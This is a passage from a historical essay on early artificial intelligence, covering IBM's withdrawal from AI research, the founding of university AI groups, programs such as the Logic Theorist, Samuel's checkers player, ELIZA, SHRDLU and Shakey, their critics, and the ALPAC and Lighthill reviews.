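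Later retellings are more dramatic. In *As I See It*, a column for users of IBM's business computers, Rozek (2014) writes that Rochester returned from Dartmouth with news that frightened IBM's customers. He says orders for the 701 "dried up" because nobody wanted a machine that would replace them, and that the loss was serious enough for IBM to announce it was suspending AI research. Rozek names no source. He also writes that Rochester asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $7,000 in 1956, but McCarthy had asked for nearly twice as much the year before. He attributes to the conference a forecast that within 20 years machines would do any work a man can do, but the conference issued no report, and the forecast comes from a book Simon published in 1965.

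The collapse in 701 orders almost certainly never happened. According to Communications of the ACM, the 701 was informally called the "Defense Calculator", and IBM sold it almost entirely to government agencies and defence contractors. The federal government controlled the delivery schedule. These customers wanted the machine for military calculations, and the Dartmouth summer meeting was unlikely to put them off. By 1956 IBM had also replaced the 701 with the 704, which Rochester was already using for his own research, so orders for the 701 would have stopped whatever anyone said at Dartmouth.

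| Detail | Who reports it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| IBM turned against AI in 1959 or 1960 | McCarthy; National Research Council | A participant's memory and an internal report that the council does not cite |
| Stockholders complained about spending on games | McCorduck, in NCCU | McCorduck's account; minutes of the meeting could confirm it |
| Sales executives feared that customers would refuse to buy | McCorduck, in NCCU | McCorduck's account; internal letters could confirm it |
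| IBM promoted the computer as a "quick moron" | McCorduck, in NCCU | McCorduck's account; sales manuals or advertisements could confirm it |
| Orders for the 701 dried up | Rozek | Nothing, and the machine's dates and customers count against it |

McCorduck's account is more credible than Rozek's, partly because she interviewed many of the people involved. The military sales are not evidence against her account, because by the late 1950s IBM had far more commercial customers than the 701 ever did. Lee's 1963 survey for IBM gives her some indirect support, since it covered beliefs about thinking machines and so shows that the company cared how people felt about them. But the survey came at least three years after IBM turned against AI, and IBM could have wanted the information for many reasons.

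The slogan is weaker evidence than it seems. Scientists had been telling people that computers only follow instructions since the 1940s, long before IBM had anything to gain from a campaign, and the War Department had written in 1946 that ENIAC could not think creatively. Salesmen who said the same in 1960 might have been calming frightened customers, or they might have been repeating what most experts believed. IBM's researchers were free to say more alarming things in print, since in 1959 the company issued Good's report on ultraintelligent machines, which mentioned human extermination.

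There is also little sign that customers stayed away. American manufacturers had more than 7,000 general-purpose computers in service by the end of 1961. But executives can worry during a boom, and a successful campaign would have left the same figures. IBM also had a simpler reason to lose interest. According to Communications of the ACM, AI produced nothing with clear commercial potential in its first few decades. A company can justify a chess program as publicity for a year or two, but it is harder to justify a whole research programme that way.

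Even if McCorduck's account is correct, the fear she describes is somewhat different from fear of a computer takeover. A manager who finds a computer "psychologically threatening" may dread being replaced or made to feel stupid, which is close to the humiliation Burck described in 1964. Rozek describes fear of losing jobs. Neither McCorduck nor Rozek describes a customer refusing a computer because it might take control of people.

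### Why the groups were at universities

IBM's change of policy came too late to explain the groups at MIT and Carnegie. It can hardly explain those at Stanford and Edinburgh either, since McCarthy went to Stanford from MIT and Michie had no connection with IBM. At most, IBM's withdrawal could have removed a competitor for researchers. If IBM had stayed in the field, it might have employed some of those who later joined the universities.

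Military money for AI went to universities because ARPA's directors trusted particular people, most of whom were professors by 1962. Defence funding is the usual explanation for the university groups, and it explains their growth well. Military agencies supplied about 80 percent of federal spending on research and development in the 1950s, and a disproportionate share went to MIT and Stanford. But the armed forces also paid companies. IBM earned more that decade from custom military systems, such as the hardware for the SAGE air defence network, than from its new lines of standard computers. Military money could therefore have built up AI at IBM or Rand just as easily.

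If researchers had simply gone where the computers were, they would have gone to IBM. Only 40 American campuses had a computer in 1957, whereas Bernstein could use IBM's first 704. At the rent IBM charged for a 7090 a few years later, the whole Dartmouth grant would have paid for about three and a half days. The universities caught up because others gave them machines or the money for them. IBM supplied the computer for MIT's Computation Center, and ARPA paid for better equipment at Stanford. Access to computers probably explains why AI grew at MIT and not at Dartmouth, where McCarthy had started.

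The founders' careers best explain where the groups were located. Simon was a professor at Carnegie before he had written a program, and Michie was a reader in surgical science at Edinburgh. McCarthy took his project with him when he changed universities. Universities also had graduate students. The professors wanted them as assistants, and the students could take up a subject that hardly any employer yet recognised. Enrolments at the American centres grew rapidly in the first decade of ARPA's support.

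Edinburgh's group formed without an ARPA programme behind it, around a man who already had a university post and wanted to build thinking machines, and it grew when a public funder gave it a large grant. Military money was therefore not necessary for founding a university AI group, although nothing in Britain matched the scale of what ARPA paid for. If fear helped to found the American groups at all, it was mainly fear of the Soviet Union, which kept military research budgets high.

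### What the founders wrote about takeover

The Dartmouth proposal is the closest thing the field has to a founding document, and it treats self-improving machines simply as a research topic. Morison's reply raises doubts about cost and clarity. MIT's agreement was verbal. Newell and Simon wrote about human problem-solving, and Licklider justified AI to ARPA as a contribution to military command. None of this mentions a fear that machines would take control. For Edinburgh, the best evidence would be the application to the Science Research Council. Howe's and Williams's histories describe the founders' aims and don't mention such a fear.

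This silence is limited evidence, because people asking for money seldom volunteer that their work might end badly, and Morison was already hesitant. The founders may have discussed the danger among themselves. But a funder had no reason to keep quiet about it, and the Rockefeller Foundation knew Wiener's work because it had paid for some of it. If its officers had been afraid of intelligent machines, they could easily have said so in the letter of November 1955.

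Embarrassment seems to have been a bigger problem than fear, because researchers expected others to find their subject silly. While Shannon and McCarthy were collecting papers for a book in the early 1950s, Shannon insisted on the modest title *Automata Studies*, because any phrase suggesting machine intelligence might look arrogant. McCarthy was unhappy with many of the papers they received and chose the name "artificial intelligence" for the summer meeting to make its aim clear. At MIT he was pleased that Wiesner had not answered his request with "a blank stare".

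In 1987, McCarthy listed science fiction among the early sources of ideas about thinking machines, but gave it little credit. He wrote that robots made good stories, but that a writer could describe their effects without any idea of how to build one. Stories of robots taking over were therefore not much use to someone trying to write programs, either as a warning or as an inspiration.

Michie is the founder most likely to have encountered the takeover argument early. He worked at Bletchley Park at the same time as Turing and Good, who both later wrote about it. But nothing in Howe's account connects the argument with Michie's decision to start a group, and Good's example shows that a person could take the idea seriously and want to build the machines even sooner.

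There is better evidence that the groups affected the fear than the reverse. Researchers at Carnegie and MIT described bold visions of what computers might achieve, and the National Research Council writes that these grew into "excessive claims" as they reached the public. The researchers had a financial reason to be bold. ARPA did not ask for particular results, but Communications of the ACM argues that the field's health depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. The same promises resembled older stories about thinking machines, so a forecast that reassured an official in Washington could easily alarm a magazine reader.

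## What the programs could do

Researchers based their promises on a small number of programs. Most of what the public heard was about eight of them: the Logic Theorist, the General Problem Solver, Samuel's checkers program, the perceptron, ELIZA, SHRDLU, and the robots Shakey and Freddy. They date from 1956 to about 1975. Their failures help show what people could reasonably have expected at the time, but later programs have surpassed all eight, so those failures are no guide to AI now. The programs were also impressive for their time. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, calls solving tiny problems "an enormous achievement" for the computers of the 1960s.

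### Two ways to prove a theorem

Newell, Simon and Shaw tested the Logic Theorist on the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. These theorems belong to the propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if".

The program worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. It first tried to derive the theorem from an axiom or an earlier theorem by substituting one expression for another. If that failed, it looked for a known statement of the form "if A, then the theorem" and tried to prove A instead. It could also join "if A then B" to "if B then C" to get "if A then C". It used rules of thumb to pick out known statements that looked similar enough to be worth trying.

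The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems it tried. Most of the 14 failures occurred because it ran out of time or memory. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, its proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than the original. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* reports that Newell, Simon and Shaw wrote up this proof with the program as a co-author, and that the Journal of Symbolic Logic evidently declined to publish it.

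The logician Hao Wang gave good reason to doubt History of Information's other claim, that the program proved theorems as well as a talented mathematician. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) describes a rival program that Wang wrote at an IBM laboratory in the summer of 1958. Wang's program used no rules of thumb. It removed one "and", "or", "not" or "if" at a time until only letters remained, and then checked them for contradictions.

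Theorem 2.45, for example, states that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. If the theorem were wrong, "P or Q" could be false while P was true. But "P or Q" is false only if P and Q are both false, so P would have to be both true and false, which is impossible. The Logic Theorist took 12 minutes to prove this theorem. Wang's program took about 3 seconds, nearly all of it spent reading in the problem and printing the answer, and proved all 52 theorems in less than 5 minutes.

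Newell, Shaw and Simon had defended their approach by arguing that an automatic procedure would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had chosen a particularly inefficient procedure for the comparison. He wrote that there was "no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife", and that the Logic Theorist had failed even to kill the chicken. His IBM 704 was faster than the Johnniac, but by far less than a factor of 240.

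The Logic Theorist still had value after Wang's result, because Newell and Simon also wanted to learn how people find proofs, and Wang's program didn't help with that. Wang agreed that partial methods would be useful in areas of mathematics that had no efficient general method. But the Logic Theorist's 38 proofs could not show that a machine needed rules of thumb to do logic. Another of Wang's programs generated about 14,000 propositions in an hour and kept about 1,000 theorems. Recognising an interesting theorem turned out to be harder than proving one, and Wang was disappointed by how many of the 1,000 were trivial.

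### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program was meant to separate the method of solving problems from their subject. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) presented it at the end of that year. The program compares the current state with the goal, finds a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces it. If the program cannot yet apply that operation, its new goal is to make the operation applicable. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis.

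The web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a short run of the program on a logic problem. Partway through, the program has "(if not P, then Q) and R" and must turn it into "(Q or P) and R". The right-hand parts already match, so it works on the left. It drops the first rule it tries because using it would require changes no easier than the problem itself. A second rule turns "if not P, then Q" into "P or Q". The program then swaps the two letters, which solves the problem after 16 goals.

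The method was general, but for every new subject a person first had to do much of the work by describing the objects, listing the operations and specifying which operations reduced which differences. In their 1969 book on the program, George Ernst and Newell reported that it had solved 11 kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but all of them were small.

The most practical success was Geoffrey Clarkson's program, which imitated an investment officer at a bank. Burck reported that it predicted the officer's choices with "astonishing accuracy", down to the number of shares. But Clarkson had first studied how this officer worked and written the steps into the program. His work showed that one expert's routine could be put into rules, but there was no evidence that the program could have worked out how to invest by itself.

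### How the checkers program chose a move

Samuel's program is the best one to follow in detail because he published almost everything about it. In his first long paper on it, from 1959, he explained that he chose checkers over chess because the simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. He also wanted a demonstration that would convince people who did not believe machines could learn.

From any position, the program listed every legal move, then every reply to each move, and so on. It normally looked at least three turns ahead. If a capture or an exchange of pieces was pending, it looked further, up to 20 turns, because scoring a position halfway through an exchange is misleading. Each move took about 30 seconds on an IBM 704.

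The program could seldom search to the end of the game, so it had to score the positions where its search stopped. It measured features such as the difference in pieces, counting two kings as three ordinary men, then multiplied each feature by a weight and added the results. Besides the piece count, it used 16 features at a time from a list of 38.

This invented example has only three features, each measured as the program's advantage over its opponent. The weights are 8 for pieces, 2 for mobility (how many moves a side can make) and 1 for control of the centre. The program has three possible moves, and the opponent has two replies to each.

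| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Pieces | Mobility | Centre | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 8 + 0 + 1 = 9 |
| A | A2 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −8 + 2 + 0 = −6 |
| B | B1 | 0 | +2 | +1 | 0 + 4 + 1 = 5 |
| B | B2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 |
| C | C1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |
| C | C2 | 0 | +3 | −1 | 0 + 6 − 1 = 5 |

Move A could lead to the highest score, 9, but a sensible opponent would answer with A2 and leave the program at −6. The program therefore values each move by the score after the opponent's best reply. That gives −6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, so the program plays B. In a deeper search, it works back from the final positions in the same way, taking the lowest score where the opponent moves and the highest where it moves itself. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

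The program then used the result to correct its scoring. Suppose that on its previous turn it had scored the board directly, with pieces level, mobility at −1 and centre at +1, for a total of 0 − 2 + 1 = −1. Looking ahead gives 3, so the earlier position was 4 points better than it seemed. The program had probably given too little weight to the centre, which counted in the position's favour, and too much to mobility, which counted against it. If the weights became 1 for mobility and 2 for the centre, the old position would score +1, which is closer to 3.

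Samuel did not let a single surprise change the weights this much. For each feature, the program kept a running figure, C, for how often the feature had pointed in the same direction as the correction:

C(new) = C(old) + (s − C(old)) / N

Here s is +1 when the feature and the correction had the same sign and −1 otherwise, and N is at least 16. A feature with a C of 0.50 would rise to 0.53 after one agreement or fall to 0.41 after one disagreement. The features with the highest C got the largest weights, and those that stayed at the bottom went back to the reserve list.

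The program could also play itself. One version adjusted its weights after every move, and the other kept its weights fixed for the whole game. When the learning version won, the fixed version copied its weights. After the learning version lost three times, the program reset that version's most important weight to zero, in case it had got stuck. Samuel never let the program change the weight for pieces, because with the sign reversed it would have learned to get better at giving its pieces away. This supports what he later told Wiener, that a machine's goals come from its programmer.

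### How well it played

Samuel reported in 1959 that his checkers program could beat him after 8 to 10 hours of play. In the first series of 28 games, its learning was "quite erratic", partly because bad play by its opponent misled it. Good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable". By the end of the series, it still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a particular corner. Its most important limitation was that it relied on a list of features written by people, and Samuel found no satisfactory way for it to generate its own.

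IBM was less careful in its claims about Samuel's checkers program. In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom the company's research newsletter described as a former Connecticut champion and "one of the nation's foremost players". A history by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later wrote a much stronger checkers program, is quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Schaeffer found that Nealey did not become state champion until 1966 and had never played in the major events. The game was a draw until Nealey gave away a king on move 16. The program later made a blunder that would have let him draw, but Nealey missed the chance. In a rematch by mail, he won one game and drew five.

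Samuel's checkers program lost to the best players. Schaeffer reports eight easy defeats in 1966, four each against Walter Hellman, the world champion, and his challenger Derek Oldbury. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel dates the Hellman match to 1965 and reports four losses by mail and a draw in one hurried game over the board. Samuel's account is probably more reliable, since he wrote it within two years of the match. Both men agree that the program could not compete with a master.

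Many people still believed that Samuel's program had solved checkers. Science News wrote in 1975 that computers could look all the way to the end of a game of checkers. When Schaeffer asked in 1992 why a Canadian funding agency had rejected his proposal for checkers research, an official replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

### Why larger problems were so much harder

Samuel estimated that following every possible path through a game of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move. A machine that examined a billion choices a second would need about 10³¹ seconds, or 3 × 10²³ years, far longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years. Samuel's computer was much slower, taking 7.5 milliseconds to score one position with 16 features.

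Each turn multiplies the number of possible positions. With eight moves available at each turn, there are 64 positions after two turns and about a billion after ten. Researchers call this the combinatorial explosion. A computer a thousand times faster could search only about three turns further.

Good programming greatly reduced the time needed to look ahead. In the example above, the program could have skipped reply C2. Move B guarantees 3 and reply C1 limits move C to at most 1, so C cannot be the better move whatever C2 scores. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the program's choice. Samuel calculated in 1967 that with eight moves a turn and perfect pruning, his program could look ten turns ahead in about five minutes instead of more than 1,000 hours. This table extends his calculation at the same speed.

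| Turns ahead | Every branch | Perfect pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 seconds | less than 1 second |
| 10 | 56 days | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 166 million years | 113 days |

Pruning roughly doubles how many moves ahead a program can search, but the number of positions keeps growing exponentially beyond that. Real programs also fell short of perfect pruning, which depends on examining the best moves first.

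The combinatorial explosion explains why researchers could learn so little about large problems from success on small ones. A method that solves a puzzle with a thousand possibilities may work only because a thousand is a small number. On a problem with a few more pieces, steps or words, the same method may take centuries instead of minutes. Burck quotes John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT, who compared themselves to pioneers on a new continent who had "tested our axes on twigs".

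A game with an enormous number of possible paths can still be solved, however. Many paths lead to the same position, and checkers has only about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it "safe to predict" that solving checkers would take ten years. The University of Alberta announced on 29 April 2007 that Schaeffer's team had solved the game, using dozens of computers for most of 18 years. The team showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

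Complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, made the difficulty more precise in the 1970s. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a fast method for deciding whether any given logical formula can be made true, by some choice of true and false for its variables, would also give fast methods for a vast range of problems whose answers are easy to check. The next year Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems, most of them about networks or sets, were equally hard in this sense. Such problems are called NP-complete, and nobody had a fast general method for any of them.

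The Logic Theorist tried to prove formulas whose letters stand for statements that are either true or false. Such a formula is a theorem exactly when no choice of true and false for its letters makes its negation true. Checking every choice takes 16 cases for a formula with four letters and more than 10¹⁸ for one with 60. The theorems in *Principia* had only a few letters, so Wang's program was fast on all of them, but it would have slowed down badly on long formulas of the harder kinds.

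Communications of the ACM quotes the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, who writes that AI's key problems turned out to be NP-complete or worse wherever researchers looked, and concludes that this dashed hopes of ingenious breakthroughs. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the theory concerns methods that must work in every case. A program that handles most cases, or settles for a good answer instead of the best one, can still be very useful. Researchers did lose a reason to expect that one clever general method would deal with everything.

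### Learning to recognise patterns

Rosenblatt's perceptron used weights instead of search. Light sensors sent signals through random wiring to a layer of intermediate units. An output unit multiplied the intermediate units' signals by weights, added them up and signalled yes if the total passed a threshold. After a wrong answer, the machine adjusted the weights. In the Navy's 1958 demonstration, it only distinguished left from right. By 1964, according to Burck, the perceptron had shown for years that it could improve at recognising letters and numbers.

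A simple version cannot learn to answer yes when exactly one of two lights is on. Call the weights of the two lights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. With both lights off the total is 0, and the answer must be no, so *t* is at least 0. With one light on the answer must be yes, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, and the machine wrongly answers yes when both lights are on.

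Intermediate units can solve this particular case, but Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved more damaging results in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Units that each receive only a limited part of the picture can never be enough for some tasks, such as deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. Muehlhauser notes that these results applied to simple versions of neural networks. They did not rule out networks with several layers of adjustable weights, which researchers did not yet know how to train well.

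In a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon had similarly said that machines for recognising patterns or translating languages might need a different kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple job and groups of components worked together. He warned that such a machine might be very difficult for people to invent. The neural networks behind today's AI fit this description quite well, although they run on ordinary digital hardware.

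### Programs that used English

By 1964 a few programs could answer typed questions, each about one narrow subject. Burck mentions BASEBALL, which answered questions about American League teams, and SAD SAM, which worked out how members of a family were related.

Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which he described in 1966, appeared to do much more, though it was much simpler. It searched a sentence for keywords, split the sentence around them and put the pieces into a ready-made reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could take the words between "you" and "me" and reply "What makes you think I hate you". It had no information about what hatred was. If it found no keyword, it asked the person to go on or returned to an earlier remark. Weizenbaum had it imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can plausibly answer a statement with a question without showing any knowledge of the world.

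Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA, asked him to leave the room while she used it. The same year he described the program, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues suggested that a similar system might treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled, and the experience led to the fear of delegation in his 1976 book. ELIZA is good evidence that people readily credit a machine with understanding, which is a reason to be careful with accounts from anyone who was impressed by a conversation with one.

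SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT and described in a 1971 thesis, used far more analysis to produce its answers. It answered questions about coloured blocks, pyramids and a box on a simulated table, and moved objects with a simulated arm. Winograd combined grammar, meaning and planning so that each could help with the others. If someone asked for a block taller than the one the arm was holding and then told the program to put "it" in the box, SHRDLU could work out which block "it" meant. If someone asked for "the pyramid" when there were three, it prompted the user to specify which one. It could also give the reason for a move by tracing the goals that led to it.

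SHRDLU could do all of this because it had a complete and correct description of its tabletop world, and Winograd could define every word in terms of a few shapes, colours, positions and actions. A conversation about a birthday party would have required facts about presents, children, money and embarrassment. Nobody knew how to supply those facts or how to find the relevant ones quickly, and expanding the tabletop world would not have helped much.

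### Two robots

Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, moved among real objects in tidy rooms, but the researchers chose large, plain blocks and wedges that were easy to see. Its camera and touch sensors sent information by radio to a computer, which kept a description of the rooms and planned the robot's actions.

Its planning program, STRIPS, used the same idea as the General Problem Solver. It described every action by what had to be true beforehand and what the action changed. Pushing a box, for example, required the robot to be beside it and changed the box's location. To plan how the robot could reach a block on a platform, STRIPS worked back from the goal. The robot had to be on the platform, which required a ramp, so it first had to push the ramp into position. STRIPS assumed that anything an action did not mention stayed the same, which was reasonable in a nearly empty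 room but would be unreliable on a street.

Shakey's planning was an achievement that influenced later planning programs. The robot's hardware and vision were much worse. It moved slowly and often had to stop to compute its position.

Edinburgh's Freddy had an arm fixed above a moving table. The second version, from about 1973, could assemble a toy car from a heap of wooden parts. An overhead camera helped it pick out and recognise the parts, which it then fitted together by touch. Its builders wrote in a 1975 paper that a new task took an hour or two of showing Freddy the parts and a day or two of programming the assembly. Freddy's assembly work was closer to useful factory work than anything Shakey did, but the robot learned only what the parts looked like, and people still had to work out how to put them together.

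### The critics and the replies

The first objections came from other scientists. In 1958 Bellman answered a paper in which Simon and Newell had declared that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create". According to *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), Bellman called their statements "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that they had a duty to alert society's leaders to developments they thought were only a decade away. This answered the charge of irresponsibility but did not show that their statements were true.

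In 1961 Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published *Computers and Common Sense*, a book against thinking machines. His first argument relied on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Taube thought this ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser replies that if the brain can be intelligent without violating the theorem, a machine might do the same. Wang had also pointed out in 1960 that nobody had found an ordinary theorem of number theory that the usual axioms could not prove, so the limit hardly mattered in practice.

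Taube also argued that translation requires intuition and that computers cannot have it, but he gave little support for the second claim. He seemed to deny that machines could learn, then conceded that some programs learned to play checkers. Muehlhauser stopped after four chapters, so this assessment covers only part of the book, though it is hard to see how the rest could fix these arguments.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 report for Rand, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", that AI's early successes on simple problems did not put it on the way to general intelligence, any more than the alchemists' early successes had put them on the way to making gold. He extended the argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought people get through large problems by recognizing what matters without examining everything else first, rather than by searching faster. A chess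 player notices a promising area of the board before counting out any moves, and a listener tolerates an ambiguous sentence because the situation makes it clear. Programs had to replace these abilities with search and exact rules, and Dreyfus argued that the combinatorial explosion would therefore stop them.

Samuel's experience supports part of Dreyfus's argument. He observed in 1967 that the better checkers players were, the more confused and intuitive their approach seemed, and that some of the best players in the world could not put their knowledge into words. But unlike Dreyfus, he concluded that programmers needed more and better rules of thumb.

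Papert replied in 1968 with an MIT memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". He accused Dreyfus of misunderstanding the programs and mocked him for suggesting that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play table tennis. He could also point to Dreyfus's embarrassing loss in 1967 to Mac Hack, a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that a ten-year-old had beaten a chess program and that no program could yet play even amateur chess.

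AI researchers enjoyed Dreyfus's loss to Mac Hack enormously, but it proved less than they thought. It showed that programs were improving and that Dreyfus was a weak player, but not that programs played as people do or that the same methods would work outside games. Dreyfus said he had been describing the programs of 1965, and he was right about those. Samuel had told Burck a year earlier that no chess program played much better than an advanced novice. But Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he had only given reasons why the methods of the 1960s could not, and Papert's objection to this was fair.

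Muehlhauser had expected to side with the AI researchers, but he found the 1965 report largely correct about the methods of its time, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that the researchers had hardly responded to its arguments and had often misrepresented them. He admits that he was judging with hindsight.

The programs gave little immediate support to takeover fear. In the early 1960s, Shannon often heard people ask what would happen if machines grew cleverer than people and started to take over. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, he answered that, judging by the "I.Q. level of machines now in existence", the problem was "a long way in the future". Unlike Taube and Dreyfus, he did not argue that machines could never get that far.

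### Public claims and results

| Program | What people said in public | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist | It found a more "elegant" proof than Russell and Whitehead's (Burck) | Proved 38 of 52 theorems; Wang's simpler method proved all 52 |
| General Problem Solver | Its techniques "reveal" that intelligent behaviour follows a determinate set of laws (Simon, in Burck) | Solved small puzzles after people had described the objects, operations and differences |
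| Checkers program | It beat one of the country's "foremost players" (IBM, in the University of Alberta account) | Beat Samuel, won one game against a strong local player, and lost to the world champion |
| Perceptron | It would walk, talk and be conscious (the Navy) | Learned to sort simple marks, letters and numbers |
| ELIZA | A similar program might treat hundreds of patients an hour (Colby and colleagues) | Rearranged people's own sentences into replies |
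| SHRDLU | It understood natural language (the title of Winograd's 1972 book) | Followed instructions and answered questions about simulated blocks |
| Shakey | It could explore the moon for months (Darrach) | Planned routes and pushed large blocks around prepared rooms |
| Freddy | It was a "versatile" assembly system (its builders) | Assembled a toy car from known parts after a day or two of programming |

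## What government reviews concluded

Taube and Dreyfus could embarrass AI researchers but had no say over their budgets. Two official reviews had more influence. In 1966 a committee in Washington assessed machine translation, and in 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published one mathematician's assessment of the whole of AI. In each case the research funders set the question, which influenced the conclusions, though later writers often cite both reviews as proof that the field had failed.

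### ALPAC and the price of a translation

The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded work on machine translation for about a decade when they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice in October 1963. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to *ALPAC* (Hutchins 1996), its members included two former translation researchers who had become disillusioned, an AI researcher, a psychologist and two linguists, one of whom soon resigned.

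ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) says an agency could support research because it was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's work, or because it was expected to bring early savings or better performance. The committee judged machine translation on the second ground because the agencies had mostly been paying for practical results, so a program could fail even if it taught linguists a great deal.

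Machine translation could not save much money because the government spent only about $13 million a year on translation. Its Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee saw no point in meeting "some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation".

The committee judged translation quality partly by tests in which the American Institutes for Research gave readers different English translations of Russian scientific documents. The table compares machine translations with human ones.

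| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected by an editor | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw machine output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected by an editor | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The committee also printed four systems' translations of an article on space biology. One turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and another turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". The committee compared these with sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM, such as "TNT is produced from coal", and noted that the older output was easier to read. Hutchins considers the comparison unfair, because the 1954 system handled only a small set of sentences chosen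 for it, while two of the four newer systems were still experimental. The objection is reasonable, but it also supports Pierce's warning that work with "miniature models of language" had been seriously deceptive.

The Air Force's machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words after editing, compared with $40 for in-house translators and $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service charged only $16, but that was per 1,000 English words, and an English translation usually has more words than the Russian original. Faster computers would not have helped much, because a large part of the Air Force's cost went on assembling the finished text with its figures and equations. Even for contract translation, only $24.57 of the $32.94 total paid for translating, according to the cost appendix published by the National Academies Press. The rest paid for graphics and proofreading.

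Raw machine output was much cheaper, as Nelson (1967) reported in Science, but the committee thought it unsatisfactory. Assuming that raw output took twice as long to read, the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers, once their time was counted. The tests in the table found that readers were only 21 percent slower. By the same reasoning, that would put the break-even point at 75 readers or more, so the case against raw output depended more on its errors than on lost time.

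Of 22 translators who tried correcting machine translations, eight found it harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six saw no difference. Hutchins notes that the committee nevertheless emphasised the complaints in its main text.

ALPAC concluded that useful machine translation did not exist and that nobody could predict when it would. It preferred computer aids for human translators, such as a West German system that printed a glossary for each document. In a small trial, translators without the glossary took 66 percent longer on average. After other scientists worried that the report might also end support for research on language with computers, Pierce separately recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year for that research.

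Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, but he warns against exaggerating its effect. Georgetown had received no money since 1963, and projects at three other universities had ended by 1964. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The committee also overstated government spending on the subject, which it put at $20 million. Hutchins estimates $12 million to $13 million, because the committee's total included computer equipment, other linguistic research and the $59,000 cost of ALPAC itself.

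The committee judged only one application. It did not examine the work of the AI groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie, which ARPA continued to fund.

### Lighthill's three categories

The British review was smaller and had a much wider subject. Brian Flowers, chairman of the Science Research Council, wrote to Sir James Lighthill in September 1971. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and was an authority on fluid dynamics with no background in AI. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, cites an expenses estimate from Lighthill's papers of £491.40, for 39 days of work at £12.60 a day.

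Behind the request was a decision about a computer for Edinburgh. Researchers there wanted the PDP-10, an American machine that most American AI researchers used, and according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) the council had concerns about the cost. Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it with four replies in 1973 (available online as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, *Lighthill Report*). The published version omits his specific comments on British research, so it does not show what he told the council about Edinburgh.

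Lighthill sorted AI research by its aims. Category A was advanced automation, which meant replacing people in particular tasks such as reading handwriting, assembling products or working out chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B was a "bridge" between the two and consisted of building robots. He used "robot" broadly, for any device that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, including chess programs and SHRDLU, which had no body.

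Lighthill found respectable but disappointing progress in category A, advanced automation, and category C, computer-based research on the central nervous system. He held automation to a demanding standard because ordinary control engineering had already produced an aircraft landing system with a certified failure rate below one in ten million. He was far more disappointed by category B, the building of robots, which was meant to be a bridge between the other two. Without a working bridge, he thought there was no reason to treat AI as a single field, and he expected it to split up over the next 25 years as its useful parts joined engineering, psychology and neurobiology.

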